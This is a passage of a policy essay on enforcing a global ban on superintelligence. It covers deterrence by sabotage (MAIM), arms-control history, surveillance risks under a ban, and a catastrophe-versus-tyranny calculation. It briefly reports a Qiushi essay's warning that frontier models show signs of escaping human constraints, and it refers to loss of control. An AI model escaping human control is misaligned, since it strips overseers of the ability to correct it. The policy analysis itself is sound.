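The size of the feared disaster makes waiting harder. If leaders believe there is a 20% chance that a data centre is training a banned model, and a 10% chance that the finished model would kill everyone, the implied risk of extinction is 2%, or 160 million expected deaths. That far exceeds the few hundred people a strike on the building might kill. The same arithmetic would favour a strike on a suspicion of 1%, but it leaves out the war that might follow, which is a very large omission if the data centre belongs to a nuclear power.

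Governments have acted on thin evidence when much less was at stake. In August 1998, the US destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with missiles, partly because a soil sample from nearby seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. Officials never produced conclusive proof. The following year the US released the owner's frozen assets, but American courts later dismissed his claims for compensation.

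How much uncertainty to tolerate is a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The negotiators failed to agree, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests. For an agreement on AI, Daley imagines the parties deciding in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Leaders would then at least not have to invent the rules during a three-day crisis.

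Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping AI chips makes breakout time short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier option because it preserves the uses of AI they consider safe, and they rely on good verification and a firm will to enforce.

A ban on autonomous operation would have almost no breakout time, which is the time between deciding to break the ban and doing so. A letting agency, for example, could break it by editing its scaffold, the software that lets an AI model take actions, and no government would respond to that with a military strike. Force is relevant to such a ban only where a violation needs a large, visible building.

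### Deterrence without a treaty

States could threaten each other's projects without agreeing to a ban. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally attack the data centres. To make this less likely to start a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities.

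MAIM needs no inspectors or council, which makes it easier to set up than the draft agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like it may emerge by default, with countries holding back to avoid provoking each other. But each state would judge its rivals' projects from its own intelligence reports.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney reject the nuclear comparison and expect the rules to be far less clear than in the Cold War. A missile launch is a definite event, and a country that failed to detect one could still retaliate afterwards. AI research advances gradually, so rivals would have to decide which step went too far and act before the project succeeded, because retaliating afterwards might be impossible.

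Another weakness is that the threat works only on people who believe in the danger. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), MAIM would restrain the main decision-makers only if they already accepted its logic. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, expects China to follow American projects closely, but notes that influential people there are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with those doubts might see no reason to threaten an American project, or to expect an attack on its own. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that better chips and methods would make the arrangement temporary. It concedes that an unrestrained race raises the risk of war too.

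Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since a state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, and no rival would trust its promises. The reply is reasonable if the targeted project is about to succeed, but an attacker would find that hardest to know. A state that attacked a failing project would have started a conflict needlessly.

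Other researchers connected with RAND would rather make states less afraid of losing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also seeks to deter conflict through resilience. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to bomb a data centre on a 20% suspicion. But resilience offers little to anyone who thinks superintelligence would kill everybody.

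### What worked against nuclear programmes

Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons programme under American pressure. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Within weeks the American government had made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied plutonium. Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons and nuclear fuel, so it could hardly refuse. Many countries depend similarly on American technology for their AI, but no government has comparable leverage over the United States or China.

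**North Korea** tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions and tightened them over the next eleven years, but North Korea held five more tests in that time. China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, never stopped trading with it completely, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. An attack was also unattractive because North Korean artillery can reach Seoul.

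Iraq shows both the uses and the limits of force. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, Saddam Hussein moved the work into a much larger secret programme, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's defeat in that war and the years of inspections that followed ended the programme. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, largely because they believed that Iraq still had banned weapons programmes, and found that the nuclear one had been defunct for twelve years.

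## Do authoritarian states have an advantage under a ban?

Critics of an AI ban fear that a closed state could sign the treaty and break it without anyone noticing. Secrecy can also lead to the opposite mistake, as in 2003, when Iraq had no nuclear programme left to hide but its government was so secretive that outsiders easily believed the worst. Secret cheating by a government would defeat a ban, but critics often conflate this danger with the separate claim that a closed state would find it easier to make its own companies and citizens obey, which would help a ban work.

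### Making people at home comply

China already has much of what it would need to enforce a ban. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, it has built the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over four years, including mandatory registration and testing of models. It also restricts foreign travel by leading AI staff. Russia makes telecoms companies install equipment that gives the security service direct access to their traffic. If a letting agency in Chengdu or Kazan ran a banned model, officials could search for it without persuading an independent judge.

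The closest test of such powers is probably China's ban on Bitcoin mining, since miners, like AI developers, run racks of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. In the spring of 2021, researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China had almost half of the world's mining capacity. The government then ordered miners to stop, and the estimate for July and August was zero. By September, China's estimated share was back above a fifth. The researchers thought that many miners had kept going and disguised their locations. Local officials sometimes helped them. Xiao Yi, the party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, had protected a large mining company by having its electricity use misreported, and in 2023 a court jailed him for life for corruption and abuse of power.

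The state shut down or drove out a large part of an industry within months but still missed a lot of it. That would be a good result for most laws, but a single hidden project could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

The smuggling of H100s into China is limited evidence of how well Beijing could enforce a ban, because the smugglers were evading American export rules and Beijing had little reason to stop them. The smuggling would matter more if Beijing later wanted to find the chips. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so Beijing would lack the usual sales and financial data.

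China's internet censorship works on most people because they don't try to evade it, though a determined person can do so in minutes. People in China reach blocked foreign services, including American chatbots, through software that disguises their connection. But when the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free software of this kind, nearly half never activated it, and almost none of the others read foreign news until the researchers encouraged them to. Similar blocking would probably keep a banned agent out of most offices, but do much less against a skilled group that badly wanted one.

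Democracies would need few extra surveillance or enforcement powers to police large data centres, since they already put inspectors in nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. Authoritarian states have a greater advantage in enforcement as a ban extends to office and home computers, because a democratic government would need warrants to search them and voters could remove it from office.

### A respectable excuse

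A government that already wanted to watch its citizens could cite the treaty as justification. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI surveillance and policing systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found the same enabling features in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. Governments pooled administrative records and gave them to the police, rules failed to deter misuse, and the people who were supposed to check the systems' decisions often didn't.

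Police in Xinjiang, China, use a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for using software that evades censorship or for consuming an unusual amount of electricity. An official looking for hidden AI chips would want the same information. Under a ban that covered small machines, the Xinjiang police could describe much of what they already do as treaty compliance.

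Governments have stretched international rules this way before. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to criminalise terrorism but did not define it. More than 140 countries passed new counter-terrorism laws over the next decade, and some used them against dissidents and journalists. Surveillance tools are also sold internationally, as Sania and colleagues note, and a seller could offer them to poorer treaty members as a way to meet their obligations. This is a guess about a treaty that doesn't exist, but it only requires governments to keep behaving as they do now.

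### Three inspections or seven

History gives more support to the claim about cheating. The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban stalled because Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes. Five years earlier, experts from both sides had agreed that about 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*.

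The American negotiator Arthur Dean explained in a letter, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), that Washington had originally wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year on their territory, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists counted more events and would have wanted up to 20 inspections. Better instruments then allowed Washington to lower its demand to between eight and ten, and later to seven. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko replied that the number had never had any foundation if the Americans could halve it.

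If the Soviet Union had hidden five illegal tests among 60 earthquakes and inspectors had chosen events at random, going from three visits to seven would have roughly doubled the chance of finding at least one test, from about 22% to 45%. Twenty visits would have raised it to 85%. In practice, inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious events. Dean also argued that three visits really meant one, because a country would never dare to use up its last.

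A misunderstanding made things worse. Nikita Khrushchev believed that Dean had told a Soviet minister the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean denied it and wrote that he had answered "emphatically no". In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) backed Dean and offered any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, a Soviet official later said that his leaders felt "hoodwinked".

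Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, that he resisted inspection because inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", rather than because he wanted to cheat. The State Department's *Editorial Note* shows that the American ambassador in Moscow suspected this in July 1962. Daley connects the problem to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival also shows it where to strike. The Soviets also had some reason to fear spying, since President Eisenhower had hoped that inspection would open Soviet society to "qualified observers".

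In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested spreading a quota over several years, in a letter printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). This didn't break the deadlock. The treaty the three powers signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from outside. It didn't cover underground tests, which became routine. Burr and Montford add that the new American data on earthquakes, which had made the experts' plan look inadequate, turned out to be wrong.

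Secrecy therefore prevented a broader treaty, even though no one had cheated. The same could happen with AI. A government with fewer working chips than its rivals believed would have good reason to keep inspectors out, and negotiators might settle for a treaty that covered only data centres visible to satellites.

### Cheating inside a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, served as one of its three depositaries, and built the largest germ-weapons programme in the world. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989 from the programme's civilian front, Biopreparat, revealed that the programme was ten times bigger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

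An accident had nearly exposed the programme ten years earlier, in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, had more than 100 stray dogs and other animals killed, and refused to let independent scientists investigate. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* records that Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. In a country with a free press, local doctors and bereaved families could have taken their doubts to journalists. This is the strongest evidence that closed states can cheat more easily, because foreign governments had a good clue and still couldn't confirm it.

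Learning about Russia's banned germ weapons work did not get Britain and the United States into its military sites. In 1992 a Russian deputy foreign minister admitted that the work had continued until that March, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. That September, the three countries agreed to reciprocal visits that would include military sites. By April 1994, British and American experts had seen five sites, none of them military, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1994). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that what has happened inside three Defence Ministry facilities since 1992 remains unknown.

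Other agreements with Moscow turned out differently.

| Agreement | How each side checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | From outside, with air samples and other instruments | Both sides moved their tests underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No agreed checks | The Soviet programme ran for 17 years after the convention took effect |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | The US spotted a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 |
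| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Resident inspectors and short-notice visits until 2001 | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the US accused Russia of a new violation in 2014 |

A closed state could hide a few thousand chips in a military basement more easily than a data centre with 100,000 chips, just as it could hide a laboratory much more easily than a radar the size of a tall building. Barnett warns that governments might refuse inspectors access to military data centres and classified research, even if they had nothing to hide.

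### Why the advantage may be smaller than it looks

Democracies keep secrets too. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada to see how easily terrorists could build one. The government called this defensive research, which the convention permits, but some arms-control experts disagreed. These projects were tiny beside Biopreparat, and the press uncovered them within a few years, so the comparison still favours open societies. But Western governments also kept quiet about some of what they knew. According to Zilinskas, a newspaper first identified Pasechnik to the public in 1994.

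American deception may have encouraged the Soviet germ weapons programme. After the United States gave up germ weapons in 1969, its intelligence services spread false stories that it was still making them. Soviet officials appear to have expanded anthrax production partly because they believed these stories, according to a book by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (described in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). A government that bluffed about secret AI projects could likewise provoke other governments to start real ones.

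Authoritarian rulers also have their own reason to want a ban. A leader who stays in power by preventing any general or minister from becoming too strong might be wary of an AI that outthinks them all and of the engineers who control it. But the same leader might see a loyal AI as a replacement for unreliable officials, and could support a ban on everyone else's systems while exempting his own.

The INF Treaty is the best reason to think that closed states can accept inspection. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, calls its verification "extremely intrusive". From 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left the plant, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. At first, each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year, far more than the seven Khrushchev had refused. In 1988, seismologists from the two countries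 also measured explosions at each other's test sites.

Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union when it accepted all this. He was already opening up the country and badly wanted to spend less on weapons. A ban negotiated in 2026 may not have such a partner. Still, Panda concludes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been more political than technical, and political obstacles can disappear within a few years.

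### What China says it would accept

China's official language on the danger of AI has become much stronger. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers, though, take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

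The essay's remedies are much more modest. Qing Yuan wants firm red lines and permanent human control of AI, but calls for neither a slowdown nor foreign inspections. Under Qing Yuan's proposals, countries would respect one another's right to choose their own form of governance, and nobody would impose a single regulatory template. Cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. Qing Yuan also attacks unilateral export controls and small clubs of countries that bypass the UN. A treaty that relied on American chip controls and a council of two would face several of these objections, even though China would hold one of the two seats.

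Three days after the essay appeared, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and his Treasury Secretary said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting adds little. The two governments had agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI, their first since 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the dialogue will be vulnerable to disputes over access and verification.

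Chinese scholars have gone further than officials, though not as far as accepting resident inspectors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants practical cooperation on safety alongside competition, as the title of her article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), suggests. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses verification through oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. It recommends that both countries develop the tools in ways both can trust, but presents these methods as possibilities that need testing and talks with the authorities. It is encouraging that a joint team could publish on the subject, but their paper is far from an offer by the Chinese government.

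### Narrowing the gap

A treaty could rely more on physical inspection and less on evidence that closed states suppress, such as reports from staff and journalists. As an invented example, suppose that satellites and inspectors have a 70% chance of finding a secret site in any country, and that staff and journalists independently have a 50% chance of exposing it in an open country but only 5% in a closed one. The total chance of exposure is then 85% in the open country and about 72% in the closed one. If better inspections raised the 70% to 95%, the totals would be about 98% and 95%, and most of the difference between the two countries would disappear.

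Seals, power meters and chip records from foreign suppliers work the same way under any political system. Interviews of the kind AI Frontiers proposes are less reliable in a police state, because engineers there may have learned the answers in advance, so inspectors should put more weight on what they can count and measure. David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that, until technical checks of running chips are ready, a treaty to halt training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would be expensive but hard to fake, since a working data centre gives off heat.

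Equal access would also help. Both sides should get the same number of visits, the same notice and the same rules for military sites. The draft superintelligence agreement falls short of this because it has lighter checks on military sites and lets the United States and China veto challenge inspections. A closed state would gain more from both provisions, since its rivals have fewer other ways to find out what it is doing. Equal access does have drawbacks for open societies. Under the 1992 agreement, Russian inspectors visited sites belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, which was unhappy about the visits.

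The hardest problem is to limit what a treaty lets a government do at home. Negotiators could forbid members to use treaty data for any other purpose, or to cite the treaty as grounds for monitoring individuals. The ban treaty would need its own clause on this because China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, in 1998 but has never ratified it. Other members would have little incentive to enforce that clause, because a government that searches too many of its citizens' computers poses no threat to its rivals. A narrow ban would restrain governments more than such a clause, because police could hardly cite a treaty that covered only large data centres to justify searching somebody's flat.

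## Could the power to enforce a ban be worse than the danger it prevents?

A ban limited to large data centres would give police few new excuses to intrude on people, but some critics doubt that any worldwide ban could stay so narrow. They argue that the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny more likely, and that such a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe too. A global tyranny could last because it would have no foreign rivals, which have helped bring down many past tyrannies.

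### From a pause to a police state

The fullest version of the argument is in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), by Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Temporary pauses can become indefinite. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a complete phase-out. A pause on AI would be especially hard to end if developers first had to prove their systems safe, because nobody knows how to do that.
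2. Countries would be tempted to defect. Governments can't even get rid of tax havens, and a country that built advanced AI alone could gain far more than a tax haven does.
3. Defecting would get cheaper. Matthew Barnett thinks it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware might cancel the increase within a decade.
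4. Better methods come from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech.

He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. He put a 10% to 50% chance on society holding back advanced AI for over ten years with no fixed end date.

His own examples show that the first step is far from inevitable. Scientists and governments soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms and the 2014 moratorium on making viruses more dangerous. Other bans, such as those on human cloning and on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, have lasted for decades without a police state. He could reply that cloning people isn't very profitable and that other countries can detect a nuclear test. His argument is therefore strongest for a ban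 that has to hold after the hardware becomes cheap, and much weaker for a pause of five or ten years.

Matthew Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of that, partly because the arguments for catastrophe had little to do with how real systems behaved. The break-ins of July 2026 are an example of real behaviour that is relevant to the debate, though they were nothing close to a catastrophe.

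### How the powers could go wrong

Whoever controls the world's AI chips controls something that nearly every business may come to need. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium to a power station without monitoring the households that use the electricity, but chip authorities may need to know what users are doing, and they can also cut users off. Governments can use control over a supply to punish critics without any censorship law. Mexico's government set up a state newsprint company, PIPSA, in 1935 to keep paper cheap, and later governments used its supplies and credit to discipline hostile publications. A chip authority could similarly delay a permit for a newspaper or an opposition party and blame a failed safety check.

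The risk of abuse depends partly on how the off switch is designed. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes comments on this from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He distinguishes a button that stops everyone's chips from one that lets its owners disable their opponents' chips and exempt their own. A government would hesitate to press the first kind because its own hospitals and banks would stop too.

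Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Within two weeks, police used it to put climate activists under house arrest. The state of emergency lasted almost two years, and before it ended, parliament wrote several of its powers into ordinary law. In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, points out that the threat in such cases is often real. There were many Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. But Barak thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case.

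Secrecy makes abuses harder to correct. Inspectors under the draft superintelligence agreement would see military sites, unreleased models and research that nobody is allowed to publish. A scientist who thought the authorities had banned a harmless method might be unable to explain publicly why it was harmless, because doing so would reveal the method.

A state that objected to all this might find it hard to leave. Under Article I of the draft, only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A state that withdrew would lose lawful access to much of the world's computing power, and could become a target for sabotage if its former partners suspected it of building superintelligence.

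### Thiel's Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel makes this argument in religious terms. In lectures quoted by Reason (2025), he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires" because he believes they argue for a world government to stop science. According to The New World, he told an interviewer that the usual answer to Armageddon is "a one world state that has real teeth". In *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, Tuddenham (2026) reports that Thiel told a closed audience in Nashville in October 2026 that the two men were exploiting AI's unpopularity, and that he cast regulation as a step towards world government.

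Without the theology, Thiel's claim is that frightened people will hand power to whoever promises them safety. That has happened often enough to take seriously. But the claim doesn't help distinguish a dangerous treaty from a useful one, since every arms-control agreement promises safety. The legionnaire label also fits Bostrom poorly, because he lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the drawbacks of a pause. Fortune (2026) objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel's fear of an all-seeing state is also somewhat selective, since he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces and intelligence agencies.

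### The quarrel over Plan A

The AI Futures Project released Plan A as a recommendation in July 2026, and critics quickly called it authoritarian. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but thinks its restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' speech and limit searches. Naam favours outside audits of AI companies, and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very rapid progress, loss of control and antisocial AI. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok objects to ceding power to new institutions without an extremely clear view of the risks and the solutions.

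Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that Plan A's chip rules resemble American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and each sale goes into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply costs $14 and nobody calls the system a panopticon. He expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries. He also says that similar American chip rules caused no outcry in January 2026, and that banks already monitor ordinary purchases.

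The comparison is good for factories and large data centres, but less reassuring about the database. Oregon required police to get a court order before searching its prescription records, but the federal Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records without one. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law overrode Oregon's requirement, so drug investigators could get patients' records on easier terms than the state had promised.

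Alexander himself explains where the comparison would fail for a ban on autonomous AI. He distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from the harm done by enforcing it, citing the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and street searches. Drug factories are few and easy to inspect, whereas cocaine users are numerous and have strong reasons to hide. The letting agency with its eight chips resembles the cocaine users. His argument that similar rules already exist is limited in the same way, because the January rules apply to companies that buy chips and don't cover whether a clerk approved a payment to a plumber.

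Even as a chip regime, Plan A raises a privacy problem that the medicine comparison misses. The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that optical taps would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask an AI to do. Alexander points out that the plan calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, under which companies keep no record of conversations. But according to the post, the plan caps the hardware for fully protected use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while allowing up to 100 million with weaker, probabilistic protection and 100 billion with none. If the world used all three allowances, full protection would cover about one-millionth of the total.

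The post also warns that governments could drop this protection without affecting the rest of the deal. Each side has a strong interest in checking the other's chips, but little in checking whether the other respects its citizens' privacy. A Plan A co-author replied in the comments that the plan would still work with much more protected use, and even without its ban on new open-weight models. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, except a complete shutdown. Given his concession, a government that adopted the plan could no longer claim that safety required keeping the protected share tiny.

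### Does an unrestrained race concentrate power more?

Scher and colleagues concede that officials could misuse their treaty's central data centres, its monitoring of training runs and its tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is much more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. The treaty would allow time to set up institutions before anyone had that power.

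This reply depends on the superintelligence obeying someone, which Scher and colleagues think unlikely with current methods. Suppose, for illustration, that a race has a 50% chance of producing superintelligence, its builders have a 20% chance of controlling it, and builders who control it have a 50% chance of using it to rule everyone else. The risk of tyranny by this route is then 5%, and the risk of losing control is 40%. If the builders instead have an 80% chance of control, the risk of tyranny rises to 20% and the risk of losing control falls to 10%. The reply is therefore most persuasive to people who think AI is fairly easy to control, many of whom see no need for a ban.

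A ban on superintelligence would also leave today's AI in place, and a government doesn't need superintelligence to search everyone's messages for signs of dissent. It could keep using existing AI for this and gain the treaty's monitoring powers as well. The training cap might also protect the leading companies, because no competitor could lawfully reproduce a top model trained before the ban.

Whether a rule concentrates power depends on whom it stops. A pause that held back all the leading laboratories equally would let others catch up, while a pause that stopped only half of them would help the rest pull ahead. Plan A tries to spread power by making companies publish their research. Barak, who warns that a decentralised future may be out of reach "via centralized means", said he loved this part of the plan.

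Some defenders of a pause doubt that voters or governments would accept totalitarian surveillance just to keep AI paused, and expect them to abandon the pause first. This is plausible for democracies, but about a quarter of the world's people live in closed autocracies, where the government wouldn't need their consent. Surveillance can also grow in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to resist. And if these defenders are right, the world would avoid tyranny only because the ban failed. A ban on autonomous AI could fail early, because officials would need to look inside ordinary offices from the start.

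### Comparing the two risks

A ban is favoured if the catastrophe risk it removes outweighs the tyranny risk it adds:

(C0 − C1) × Bc > (T1 − T0) × Bt

C0 and C1 are the probabilities of an AI catastrophe without and with the ban, T0 and T1 are the corresponding probabilities of lasting tyranny, and Bc and Bt measure how bad the catastrophe and the tyranny would be. The two examples below use invented numbers and assume tyranny would be 80% as bad as the catastrophe. They differ only in the risk of tyranny without a ban.

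| | Low tyranny risk without a ban | High tyranny risk without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe without a ban (C0) | 10% | 10% |
| Catastrophe with a ban (C1) | 4% | 4% |
| Tyranny without a ban (T0) | 2% | 8% |
| Tyranny with a ban (T1) | 12% | 12% |
| Catastrophe risk removed, weighted | 6 | 6 |
| Tyranny risk added, weighted | 8 | 3.2 |
| Result | Against the ban | For the ban |

With these numbers, the answer changes when T0 reaches 4.5%. If T0 were higher than T1, as Scher and colleagues believe, the ban would reduce both risks. Nobody can measure T0, and critics tend to leave it out. Some opponents of a pause also argue that AI naturally concentrates power. If they are right, T0 is higher and the case against a ban is weaker.

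The comparison also depends on how much weight each outcome gets. Some critics think a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, because it might inflict enormous suffering for a very long time. If tyranny were twice as bad as the catastrophe, the ban in the right-hand column would come out worse, by 8 to 6.

The design of the ban also matters. If a narrow chip regime cut T1 to 5%, it would pass even in the left-hand column, where it would add only 2.4 of weighted tyranny risk. If a ban on autonomous AI needed so much monitoring that T1 rose to 20%, it would fail even in the right-hand column. It would add 9.6 of weighted tyranny risk there and remove 6 of catastrophe risk, even if it removed as much catastrophe risk as the chip regime. The worst design is a ban that is easy to evade, because it adds nearly all of the tyranny risk and removes hardly any of the danger from AI.

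The formula leaves out the risk of a war to enforce the ban and the benefits of AI that a ban would delay, including possible medical advances. It also can't settle the disagreement about C0. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind thinks people's reactions to proposals like Plan A depend mostly on whether they fear AI, companies or governments taking over. Mowshowitz thinks these reactions depend more on whether people expect superintelligence at all, and says that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A.

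Buterin says he doesn't know which world he is living in. He suggests that both sides agree now on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Both could accept, since sceptics don't expect these events and worriers do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since AI developers have rushed past earlier red lines. The agreement also wouldn't help with a catastrophe that came without warning.

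### A council of two

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an Executive Council that would at first have only two members, the United States and China. They kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly, and chose these two countries because they matter most to any deal on AI. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI.

Each member has a veto over challenge inspections, and neither could outvote the other. This protects the two governments from each other, since Washington could not extend the treaty's powers over Beijing's objection, or the reverse. It gives much less protection to the about four-fifths of the world's people who live elsewhere, because their governments would have no vote at first. If both members wanted to keep a troublesome third country short of chips, the veto would not help that country.

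The vetoes matter more because of how long the treaty could last. Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their possible conditions for lifting it include a field of safety research with years of success behind it, and world leaders might add others, such as a solution to unemployment. If lifting the ban took both governments' votes, either could keep it in force indefinitely by saying it wasn't convinced the conditions had been met. Negotiators could instead have the treaty expire unless both governments renewed it, but then either could end it by refusing.

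Plan A has no such council, and its procedure for disputes is vague. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are supposed to replace such contests with rules. The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. Friedman adds that calling the system "trustless" is a mistake, because each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and whoever settles disputes.

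### Do legal limits on surveillance hold?

Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral controls, narrow mandates and transparency as safeguards against abuse. Other options include expiry dates, courts and a right to leave. Governments have tried most of these safeguards on surveillance powers, with mixed results.

Narrow mandates tend to widen. The British government defended its surveillance law of 2000 as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. In 2008 Poole council used it to follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that this was unlawful, and Parliament later made councils get a magistrate's approval. These corrections came only after the family had found out and complained, whereas few people ever learn that someone has searched their AI logs.

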